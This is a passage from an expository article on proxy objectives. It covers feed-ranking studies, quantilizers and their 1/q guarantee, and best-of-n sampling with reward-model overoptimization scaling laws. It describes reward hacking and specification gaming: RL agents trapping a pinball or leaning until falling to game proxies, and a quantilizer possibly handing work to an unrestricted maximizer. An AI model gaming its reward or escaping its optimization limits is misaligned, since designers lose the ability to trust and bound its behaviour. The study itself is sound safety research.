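With the new feeds, though, an index of users' experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, and their wellbeing and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly. Add News, which had the largest estimated effect on hostility, also had the largest reported drop in user experience, at 0.068 SD. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the team did too little testing with users, or that news about the other party is unpleasant. The ranking that moved toxic posts down had no significant effect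 on user experience. The designers wanted to reduce hostility or inform the public, but a user opening a feed may have neither goal.

### From an interview to a ranking

Another way to correct the objective is to ask each user for one. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* starts from the observation that people leave out a great deal when they describe the feed they want. Its system turns a conversation into a ranking in five steps:

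1. The user writes a short description. One participant asked for current events and news about "my community".
2. A language model asks questions one at a time, first about the purpose of the feed, then about topics, and finally about qualities such as tone. It asked this participant which region "my community" meant, and the answer was northeast Ohio. Users mark each preference as mild, ordinary or essential, and the model moves to the next stage once it has what it needs.
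3. The model writes a detailed specification, which the user can correct. It describes the posts that deserve a score of 0.8 to 1, those that deserve less, and those that deserve 0.
4. A first prompt based on the specification filters out irrelevant posts, and a second scores the rest. When the researchers used a single prompt for both jobs, off-topic posts got high scores for their other qualities.
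5. The system sorts the posts by score. It ignores popularity, recency and who wrote them.

The researchers tested this on 400 Americans, using a fixed collection of 20,000 Bluesky posts. Everyone first wrote a short description, which produced a baseline feed. Half then took the interview, while the other half wrote a second description guided by written instructions to consider purpose, topics, feelings and things to avoid. Participants then rated the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds.

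| Second feed built from | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The second group had also described their feed a second time, but this brought no reliable gain, so the questions themselves seem to have helped. Interviewed participants liked 56% and disliked 22% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% and 28% in the baseline.

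The interview also made participants more critical. They rated even their baseline posts lower than the other group did, perhaps because they had thought more about what they wanted. If so, their ratings may be closer to their reflective goals. But they had also just spent several minutes committing to a specification, so they may have judged posts by whether they matched it.

### Inferring reflective value from behaviour

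Interviews take time, so several researchers have tried to infer reflective preferences from behaviour that platforms already record. They usually try to separate impulsive decisions from considered ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and whose impulsive system 1 decides for how long. If that is right, a platform should learn from whether people engage and ignore for how long.

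The same reasoning applies to whole visits. A person may scroll for an hour on impulse but decide more calmly the next morning whether to open the app again. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users as visiting more often when the value of what they see exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less often when it falls short. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues' *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), which *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites, likewise uses the timing of events to separate utility from engagement.

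This requires the decision to return to be a considered one, or at least requires the platform to know how much of it is habit. Suppose the chance that someone returns tomorrow is

0.3 + 0.2v + 0.01m,

where v is 1 if today's visit was worthwhile and 0 if it wasn't, and m is its length in minutes, which builds habit. A worthless 40-minute visit spent on angry threads gives a return chance of 0.7. A worthwhile ten-minute visit spent on friends' news gives 0.6. A system that maximizes return visits therefore chooses the angry threads. If the platform knew the habit term, it could subtract it, leaving 0.3 for the threads and 0.5 for the friends. Allcott and colleagues needed a randomized payment to estimate how strongly use today raises use later, and an ordinary log of visits contains no such experiment.

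A platform must also work out which posts made a visit worthwhile, and rule out other reasons for coming back, such as a notification or a job that requires the app. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* assumes that interest declines with extended use, in which case a user who stays away may need a rest rather than better posts.

More data of the same kind doesn't always help. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows that if both systems influence every choice, choices between two options are not enough to reveal the deliberate ranking. Adding choices among three options solves this if people choose as the model assumes. That setting is much simpler than a feed, where nobody sees all the options at once.

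A less ambitious approach is to check which actions reflect people's stated values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in posts. Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. For reposts, the average rank correlation was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans. For replies, it was −0.07 and 0.06, probably because people often reply to argue. Yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Reducing that weight would be a simple correction, though the evidence on individual actions comes from only 149 people over one day.

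The same study offers some support for the default. Posts from the accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their values, while the values that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15. A newest-first feed shows posts from those accounts without the ranking's selection, so it should keep much of the positive correlation without inferring anything.

A system may identify a person's motive correctly but be unable to determine whether the person endorses it. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from their recorded activity. For one participant, it identified a tension between cooking with friends and his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed about the tension but didn't think he should cook less. Another participant's results were skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break.

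### Stated wishes under pressure

*You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study using the film site MovieLens, found that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. But people can't do this for thousands of posts a day, so a platform has to predict what they would say. That prediction is a new proxy, and it can fail in the same ways as the old one.

Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. If they had kept it, the ranking would have rewarded long comments, and commenters who noticed could have gained reach by padding theirs. Interview specifications can be gamed in the same way. If a specification favours calm posts that link to a reputable source, someone can write a misleading post in a calm tone and add such a link.

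A feed can completely lose qualities that users want but forget to ask for. The interview system's score doesn't reward variety across the feed as a whole, and participants who preferred their baseline often complained that the interview feed was repetitive. This is a small-scale example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's problem of omitted attributes. Extra preferences can also crowd out the main one. A participant who had asked for Star Wars posts found more of them in the baseline feed, apparently because posts that satisfied the other preferences had displaced them in the interview feed.

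The strength of the selection also matters, because stronger selection makes the posts shown more likely to include ones the model has overrated. Milli and colleagues built a hypothetical feed from the posts users rated highest, keeping about half of a pool of fewer than 20. The interview system screens at least 10,000 posts and shows 20, or at most one in 500. Designers can mark down posts whose scores are uncertain, as pessimistic reward models do, or select less strongly.

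A corrected objective can also distort what users believe. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement ranking in a simulated social network made people overestimate how common moralizing and emotional political posts were. A bridging algorithm showed people fewer of these posts but led them to underestimate how common some kinds were.

Time and computation are more ordinary obstacles. Participants took about 40 minutes to complete the interview study, including the ratings, and a language model had to read thousands of posts for each feed. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 Bluesky users who built feeds by describing them in words. The users found the feeds useful for discovering posts and filtering out irrelevant ones, but making them took more effort than they were used to. People's goals also change, so somebody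 has to keep the description up to date. A newest-first feed only requires them to maintain the list of accounts they follow.

### Comparisons with a chronological feed

Most of these studies don't test a corrected objective against a default. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues compared their feeds with the platforms' own rankings, and the interview study used feeds built from short descriptions. These studies show that some corrections improve on some optimizers, but a newest-first feed might have done as well or better.

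*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a Bluesky trial that randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one used a corrected ranking that reduced the influence of politically extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* explains that the correction was meant to reduce the reach of accounts that engagement ranking over-amplifies, not to judge content, although the design also included filters for toxicity and constructive dialogue.

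Engagement ranking showed 5.1% more moralizing, emotional and group-focused content than newest-first order before the election and 23.1% more after it. The corrected ranking showed about 6–7% less than engagement ranking. If that reduction was the same in both periods, the corrected feed had about 2% less of this content than the newest-first feed before the election, but about 15% more after it (1.231 × 0.935 = 1.151). The newest-first default therefore seems to have done as well as the correction before the election and better after it. After the election, engagement ranking reduced people's enjoyment of Bluesky, while the corrected ranking preserved or improved it.

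No comparable trial has tested an interview-built feed, or one trained on return visits, against newest-first order. A fair test of interview feeds would need at least three groups, because these feeds draw on posts from the whole platform while a newest-first feed usually shows only followed accounts. The first group would see posts from followed accounts in newest-first order. The second would see posts from the same accounts ranked by interview, and the third would see posts from the whole platform ranked by interview. After several weeks, comparing the first two groups would show the value of the ranking, and comparing the last two would show the value of the larger pool.

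## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the better part of a trusted distribution

Designers who don't fully trust a proxy, corrected or not, can limit how hard the system selects for high scores. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, describes a hypothetical system that has to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would make whichever trades it expected to earn the most, however strange. A quantilizer might pick at random from the most profitable 10% of the trades that people ordinarily make.

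### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a reference policy, a proxy and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It chooses an action as follows:

1. It sorts the possible actions from the highest proxy score to the lowest.
2. It goes down the list, adding up the probabilities that the reference policy gives the actions, and stops when the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, it counts only the part that fits.
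3. It discards everything else, divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1, and draws an action at random.

With q = 1, a quantilizer discards nothing and imitates the reference policy. As q shrinks, it comes closer to full optimization, but it never takes an action that the reference policy would never take.

In the three-answer example, the proxy ranks answer 3 first, then answer 1, then answer 2. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer takes 0.02 from answer 3, which is all of its probability, and the remaining 0.48 from answer 1, which has 0.49. Dividing by 0.5 gives these answers new probabilities of 0.04 and 0.96, so the average acceptability is 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.88.

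| q | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the default) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The proxy score rises with each row down the table. Acceptability peaks at q = 0.51, where the quantilizer has just dropped answer 2, and falls below the default's 0.743 when q is below about 0.064.

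Quantilizing protects against overrated actions only if they are rare under the reference policy. Wahi's two proxies for a system with five outputs illustrate this. With proxy A, which overrates two rare outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 earns a true reward of 0.79, compared with 0.3085 for the default and a peak of 0.67 in Wahi's own calculation. With proxy B, which overrates the most common output, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would produce only that output and earn a true reward of zero.

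### The 1/q guarantee

Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer either discards an action or divides some or all of its probability by q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the proxy leaves out and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

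Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the reference policy's. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the costs are or which actions carry them. If one of the 100 newest posts in a feed is a scam, picking a post at random shows it 1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer shows it at most 10% of the time, while full engagement ranking might show it every time.

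The three-answer example reaches the bound exactly. The proxy overrates only answer 3, by 0.24, so the average overestimate is 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048 under the default and 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 at q = 0.1, which is ten times as much. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple.

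Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score of any strategy with this guarantee. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, it could break the bound, because all the hidden cost might fall on that action. A strategy that keeps the bound for every possible cost must therefore give each action a probability of at most p(a)/q. The quantilizer maximizes the average score within these limits by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the total reaches 1.

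*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies this reasoning to agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy and a reward for imitating people. Such an agent still chooses a single action. If actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, the reference policy gives each exact action zero probability, so there is no limit on the hidden harm the agent could cause.

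### When the proxy leaves out benefits as well as costs

A proxy can omit good things too. Carey writes the true performance of an action as

U\*(a) = U(a) + I(a),

where U is the proxy and I is the hidden part, which can be positive or negative. The reference policy comes from human demonstrations, and the designer trusts it only to the extent that I averages at least −k under it. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention something as long as the demonstrations include it. Carey then asks which strategy has the best worst case, and the answer depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

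If the hidden value of an action can't exceed some limit c, quantilizing has the best guarantee. On average, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

(its average proxy score) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Taylor's setting, which has hidden costs but no hidden benefits, is the case c = 0. The best q may still be 1, for example when the proxy barely distinguishes between actions, because leaving the reference policy then adds risk for almost no gain.

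A larger c makes quantilizing riskier. Suppose 90% of people's actions have a hidden value of +1 and 10% have a hidden value of −9. The average is zero, so the reference policy looks harmless. But if the harmful actions also have the highest proxy scores, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only those and loses 9 every time. MIRI likewise warns in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

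Suppose instead that the hidden value can't fall below −b but can be arbitrarily high. Full optimization then guarantees the highest available proxy score minus b, and imitation guarantees the reference policy's average proxy score minus k. No strategy guarantees more than the better of these. The actions that a quantilizer with q below 1 discards might hold all the hidden benefits, so it guarantees only its average proxy score minus b. Full optimization guarantees at least as much. If the reference policy averages 5, the best action scores 10 and k is 1, imitation guarantees 4 and full optimization guarantees 10 − b, which is higher whenever b is less than 6.

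If hidden costs and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the reference policy has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the reference policy does and another less often. A huge hidden cost on the first action and a huge hidden benefit on the second could cancel out under the reference policy but leave a large net cost under the other strategy.

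Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) considers this unlimited case the right model for a fully general autonomous agent, whose actions can have complex effects far into the future. Taylor's assumption might suit narrower tasks that meet four conditions. First, doing somewhat better than a person must be enough. Second, the proxy or the demonstrations must cover everything important. Third, the system must not cut off rare, very large benefits that people's ordinary behaviour brings. Fourth, the proxy must rise steeply enough to make leaving the reference policy worthwhile. A social media feed could easily fail the third condition. A friend's post about a bereavement may get few clicks but matter a great deal to the reader, and a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks by predicted clicks would probably discard it.

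### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, the true performance measure differed from the proxy that the system received.

| Task | True performance | Proxy | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Getting a car over a hill to the finish line quickly | How far to the right the car is at each moment | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
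| Hopper | Keeping a one-legged robot hopping forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The demonstrations were 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each task, Carey trained one neural network to imitate all the recordings. To approximate quantilizers, he trained others to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores, using several values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. The optimizer was a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

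In all three tasks, the optimizer gamed the proxy and the quantilizers outperformed it. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger q did not improve on imitation much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract states that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the optimizer but not of imitation in Mountain Car or Video Pinball.

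Contrary to what the theory predicted, quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where leaning forward went with better performance in the human recordings. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for a quantilizer's guarantee, because the hidden part of its score is a penalty and can't be positive. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas the trained networks only approximate one from a limited number of recordings. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't clearly raise the proxy score, so the networks apparently failed to reproduce the better games. The top eighth of the 380 games gave them only about 48 to learn from. In Mountain Car, the proxy score did rise as q fell, so the problem may be the proxy itself. A recording in which the car lingers on the right-hand hill can score higher on it than one in which the car finishes promptly.

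### Where the reference policy comes from

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Random actions don't work for most tasks. A coffee-making robot that receives random motor commands will almost always twitch on the floor, so q would have to be astronomically small for the robot to make any coffee, and the factor 1/q would be correspondingly large.

The usual suggestion for the trusted distribution is human behaviour, but a model that predicted a person perfectly would often give one action a probability close to 1, leaving a quantilizer little to choose between. A designer could get more variety by predicting what the person would do under slightly different conditions, for example if the options appeared in another order or the person had just thought of a random word. People often miss good options because they don't think of them, and such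 changes would bring more of those options into the distribution. The changes can also make the distribution worse if they affect something the decision should depend on, such as the room's temperature when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

An imperfect imitator causes a different problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful statistical imitator has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because in an unfamiliar situation it has too little data to rule them out. Their results concern KL penalties, but they describe quantilization as closely related. The 1/q bound has the same weakness because it limits a quantilizer's expected harm to 1/q times the imitator's, not the person's. If a person would never wire all of a company's money to a stranger, but the imitator gives this a probability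 of 0.001, a 0.01-quantilizer could do it 10% of the time.

### Repeated choices

The 1/q bound covers a single choice. With two independent choices at the same q, a particular pair of actions can be up to 1/q² times as likely as under the reference policy. For n choices the bound is (1/q)ⁿ, which exceeds a million when q = 0.5 and n = 20.

Taylor illustrates this with a two-round game. In each round, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. The reference policy picks numbers uniformly at random, so its total averages 1. An agent that quantilizes each round separately with q = 1/8 picks at random from the numbers above 0.875. Its total averages 1.875, but its expected hidden cost can be 64 times the reference policy's. An agent that instead quantilizes over pairs of numbers, with the same q, picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its total averages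 only 1.67, but its expected hidden cost is at most eight times the reference policy's.

The compounding doesn't matter if the costs add up over the choices. Each choice then has at most 1/q times its usual expected cost, and so does the total. For example, a scam post in a feed does the same harm whatever post comes next. Other harms depend on the combination. Ten posts in a row about dieting may be harmful even if one is not. If one post in 20 is about dieting, independent random picks produce ten in a row about once in ten trillion tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 that fills each slot separately could do it every time if those posts have the highest scores.

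Taylor gives a more extreme example, in which a trading system decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the reference policy is equally likely to choose either. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. No single decision is unusual, but together they could form a dangerous program. A system that quantilizes each decision by profit almost certainly wouldn't produce one. The example shows only that a designer can't assume the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision.

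An agent can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing only once. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that explores at random until it has seen every state, some of which display false rewards. It then picks at random among the states whose displayed reward reaches a threshold, goes there and stays. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and 100 states reach it, five of which are actually worth nothing. The agent's expected true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while an agent that went to the state with the highest displayed reward might get nothing. This works only if exploring every state does no lasting harm.

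In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to sequences of choices more generally, in posts that LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, collects. Kosoy attaches the unknown penalty to the states a system passes through instead of to whole plans, and lets the penalties add up over time. A policy's worst case is then

(its average reward) − η × (its largest visiting ratio),

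where η is the average penalty under the reference policy. A visiting ratio is the share of time the policy spends in a state divided by the share the reference policy spends there, with later moments counting for less. Take a traffic system with η = 0.01. One policy earns a reward of 0.9 but keeps the on-ramps blocked 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for human drivers. If that is its largest ratio, its guarantee is 0.9 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.4. Another policy earns 0.7 and never spends more than three times as long in any state as human drivers do, so its guarantee is 0.67.

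Kosoy proved that the best policy under this measure can depend on the current state alone if the weight on later moments shrinks geometrically. This policy generally has to make some choices at random, as a quantilizer does. An algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the designer needs a complete model of the environment, and the penalties must depend on states. The method would catch the dangerous program in Taylor's trading example only if the state included everything recorded so far, which would make the number of possible states double every minute.

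In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) suggests setting a limit for the whole plan and then generating the plan one action at a time, with each choice depending on those before it. This resembles quantilizing each action separately when the costs of two actions are independent, and quantilizing over pairs when they interact. A commenter on Gillen's post doubts that the space of plans can often be split up exactly this way.

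Repetition also increases the risk that a quantilizer will hand its work to an unrestricted maximizer, which could be an effective way to get a high score. MIRI replies that such a step would be bizarre under the reference policy, so a quantilizer would rarely take it. If a person would take it in one decision out of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so in at most one out of 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, though, it could be expected to happen once. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own method of choosing when it improves itself or builds a successor. Gillen accepts that quantilizers aren't always stable in this sense and proposes penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected.

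### Quantilizers and short outputs

A 2021 post listed on LessWrong, by the user itaibn0, argues that a quantilizer is no safer than a full optimizer limited to a few bits of output. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's outputs and were generally not satisfied with the idea, so the post concludes that quantilizers fail too.

Suppose an optimizer may output any strategy that takes n bits to describe, and the reference policy picks strategies by generating random bits. The best n-bit strategy then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly smaller than that scores at least as well, because everything in its top fraction ranks at least as high as that strategy. Conversely, an optimizer with little more than n bits can match a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. In a long pseudo-random list of strategies, about one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ,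 so one will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries, and the optimizer can specify it by its position in the list. For q = 1/1,024, about ten bits are enough, plus a constant for describing the list.

This is a good argument against quantilizing over random strategies with a tiny q, but it is much weaker when the reference policy is human behaviour. A 0.25-quantilizer over people's actions corresponds to an optimizer that uses two bits to select one of four things a person might have done. Such an optimizer can do little damage if all four options are ordinary. The equivalence also covers only proxy scores, not hidden costs. An optimizer with a fixed list always selects the same strategy, which might carry all the hidden cost. A bound like the quantilizer's applies only if the system draws a fresh list from the reference policy each time.

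The comparison does help us interpret q as log₂(1/q) bits of selection. As a rough intuition, Gillen suggests that a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions is about as capable as the best person in 1,000.

### Setting q from evidence

*Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can respond to stronger optimization: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the three-answer example, true reward rises and then falls. A designer who sees only the proxy score can't tell these patterns apart, because the score goes up in all of them.

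If the designer can bound by k how much the proxy overrates the reference policy's actions on average, the 1/q bound guarantees that the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The designer can then choose the q that maximizes this guarantee. Gillen notes that Taylor derived q from this kind of bound on average error, and that the best strategy under such a bound is always a quantilizer.

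The three-answer example shows how the choice depends on the evidence. Suppose the designer samples answers from the default, checks how acceptable each one really is, and measures an average overestimate of 0.0048, which matches the true average. For 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin to add to this estimate of about 0.12 with 100 answers and about 0.04 with 1,000.

| Answers checked | Limit k | Guarantee at q = 1 | Guarantee at q = 0.51 | Guarantee at q = 0.1 |
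|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.425 | 0.371 | −0.648 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.189 |
| Unlimited | 0.005 | 0.547 | 0.611 | 0.576 |

With 100 checked answers, the default has the best guarantee. With about 330 or more, q = 0.51 has the best guarantee, and it also has the highest true acceptability. The designer can choose it without discovering that answer 3 is the overrated one. More evidence justifies more optimization, but in this example no amount would justify q = 0.1.

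Gillen's own proposal replaces each plan's single proxy score with a probability distribution over possible scores, which also represents the system's uncertainty. The designer tests this distribution on examples held back from training to find a limit on how badly it predicts the true value of ordinary plans. The same 1/q argument limits how much worse the predictions can become when the system moves away from ordinary plans. The system then picks the random strategy that does best in the worst case across all value functions within that limit. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the strategy also excludes the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too uncertain, which Taylor's quantilizer never does.

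Theoretical limits can be very loose. Gillen cites one that puts the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier at no more than about 16%, when the estimated true rate is 1.8%. A loose limit leads to a larger q than necessary, which is safe but gives up some performance. It also tempts designers to lower q by hand, although Gillen hopes they will interfere less with a value that comes from theory. A more serious problem arises if the held-back examples don't resemble the situations the system will meet. The limit then no longer holds, and the system may select much too strongly.

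Gillen's post opens by claiming that the method can solve the problem of over-optimizing a proxy. One commenter replied that it only limits the damage, and Gillen agreed that it would still slightly favour plans whose value it overestimates. Another commenter pointed out that almost every way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some set of possible errors. Quantilizing and a KL penalty, for example, are optimal against different sets, so a designer still has to judge which errors the proxy is likely to contain.

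## Best-of-n sampling

A quantilizer has to know which outputs make up the top fraction of the reference policy, and nobody can list every answer a language model might give. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect but needs only samples:

1. Draw n answers to a prompt independently from the reference model.
2. Score each answer with the proxy. This is usually a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers.
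3. Return the answer with the highest score.

With n = 1, this is imitation. As n grows, it approaches full optimization over the answers the reference model can produce.

Best-of-n sampling can return only an answer it has drawn. An answer with probability p under the default appears in n draws with probability at most np, so best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely as the default does. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit, so both guarantee that the expected hidden cost is at most n times the default's.

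A quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks from the top tenth, without favouring higher scores within it. Best-of-10 favours the highest scores, but 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) all ten draws miss the top tenth and it returns a lower-scoring option.

### The three-answer example and the KL bound

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. If F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a given answer, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower, best-of-n returns that answer with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. In the three-answer example, answer 2 has the lowest score and wins only if every draw is answer 2, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Answer 3 wins if it appears at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Answer 1 wins the rest of the time, so the average acceptability is

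0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average proxy score | Average acceptability | Acceptability of a quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the default) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.626 | 0.762 | 0.740 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 0.400 |

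Acceptability peaks at n = 4 and is below the default's from n = 19 on, while the proxy score keeps rising. Best-of-n selects less strongly than a quantilizer with the same limit, so here it gains less acceptability at first and loses less later.

Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n has moved from the reference model by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Many papers put it at exactly

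log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit. It is accurate when each answer is so unlikely that n draws rarely repeat one, as with most long answers. In the three-answer example, the true divergence is 0.47 at n = 4, where the formula gives 0.64, and 3.10 at n = 100, where it gives 3.62.

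The formula's value grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. The rate at which best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the reference model on proxy score also levels off. It is at most n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 99.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

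For best-of-n, the gain in gold score over the default followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it in an experiment up to n = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/2β and vanishes at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL grows with the logarithm of n, reaching that point can take an enormous number of draws. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about six draws and vanishes at about 147. If a better proxy halves β, the gain peaks at about 147 draws and vanishes at about 24 million. If the formula holds that far, best-of-n with a good proxy may lose much of its gain but will hardly ever do worse than the default.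 The three-answer example fails much sooner because the answer the proxy scores highest is bad and turns up once in every 50 draws.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in gold scores, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

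### What later work changed

In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that this curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

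σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the default brings no more guaranteed gain and risks over-optimization. Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising K by log 10, or about 2.3, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws.

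They tested the effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they found the n with the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, that peak score closely followed √(log M) (R² = 0.992). Plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so this test doesn't separate the two, but it rules out growth in proportion to M (0.571). Under either rule, the peak score rises slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

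Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold. The threshold depends partly on ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the average error on selected answers is at most ε√n. If the highest possible reward is 1 and ε is 0.05, this bound is 0.1 for n = 4 and 0.5 for n = 100.

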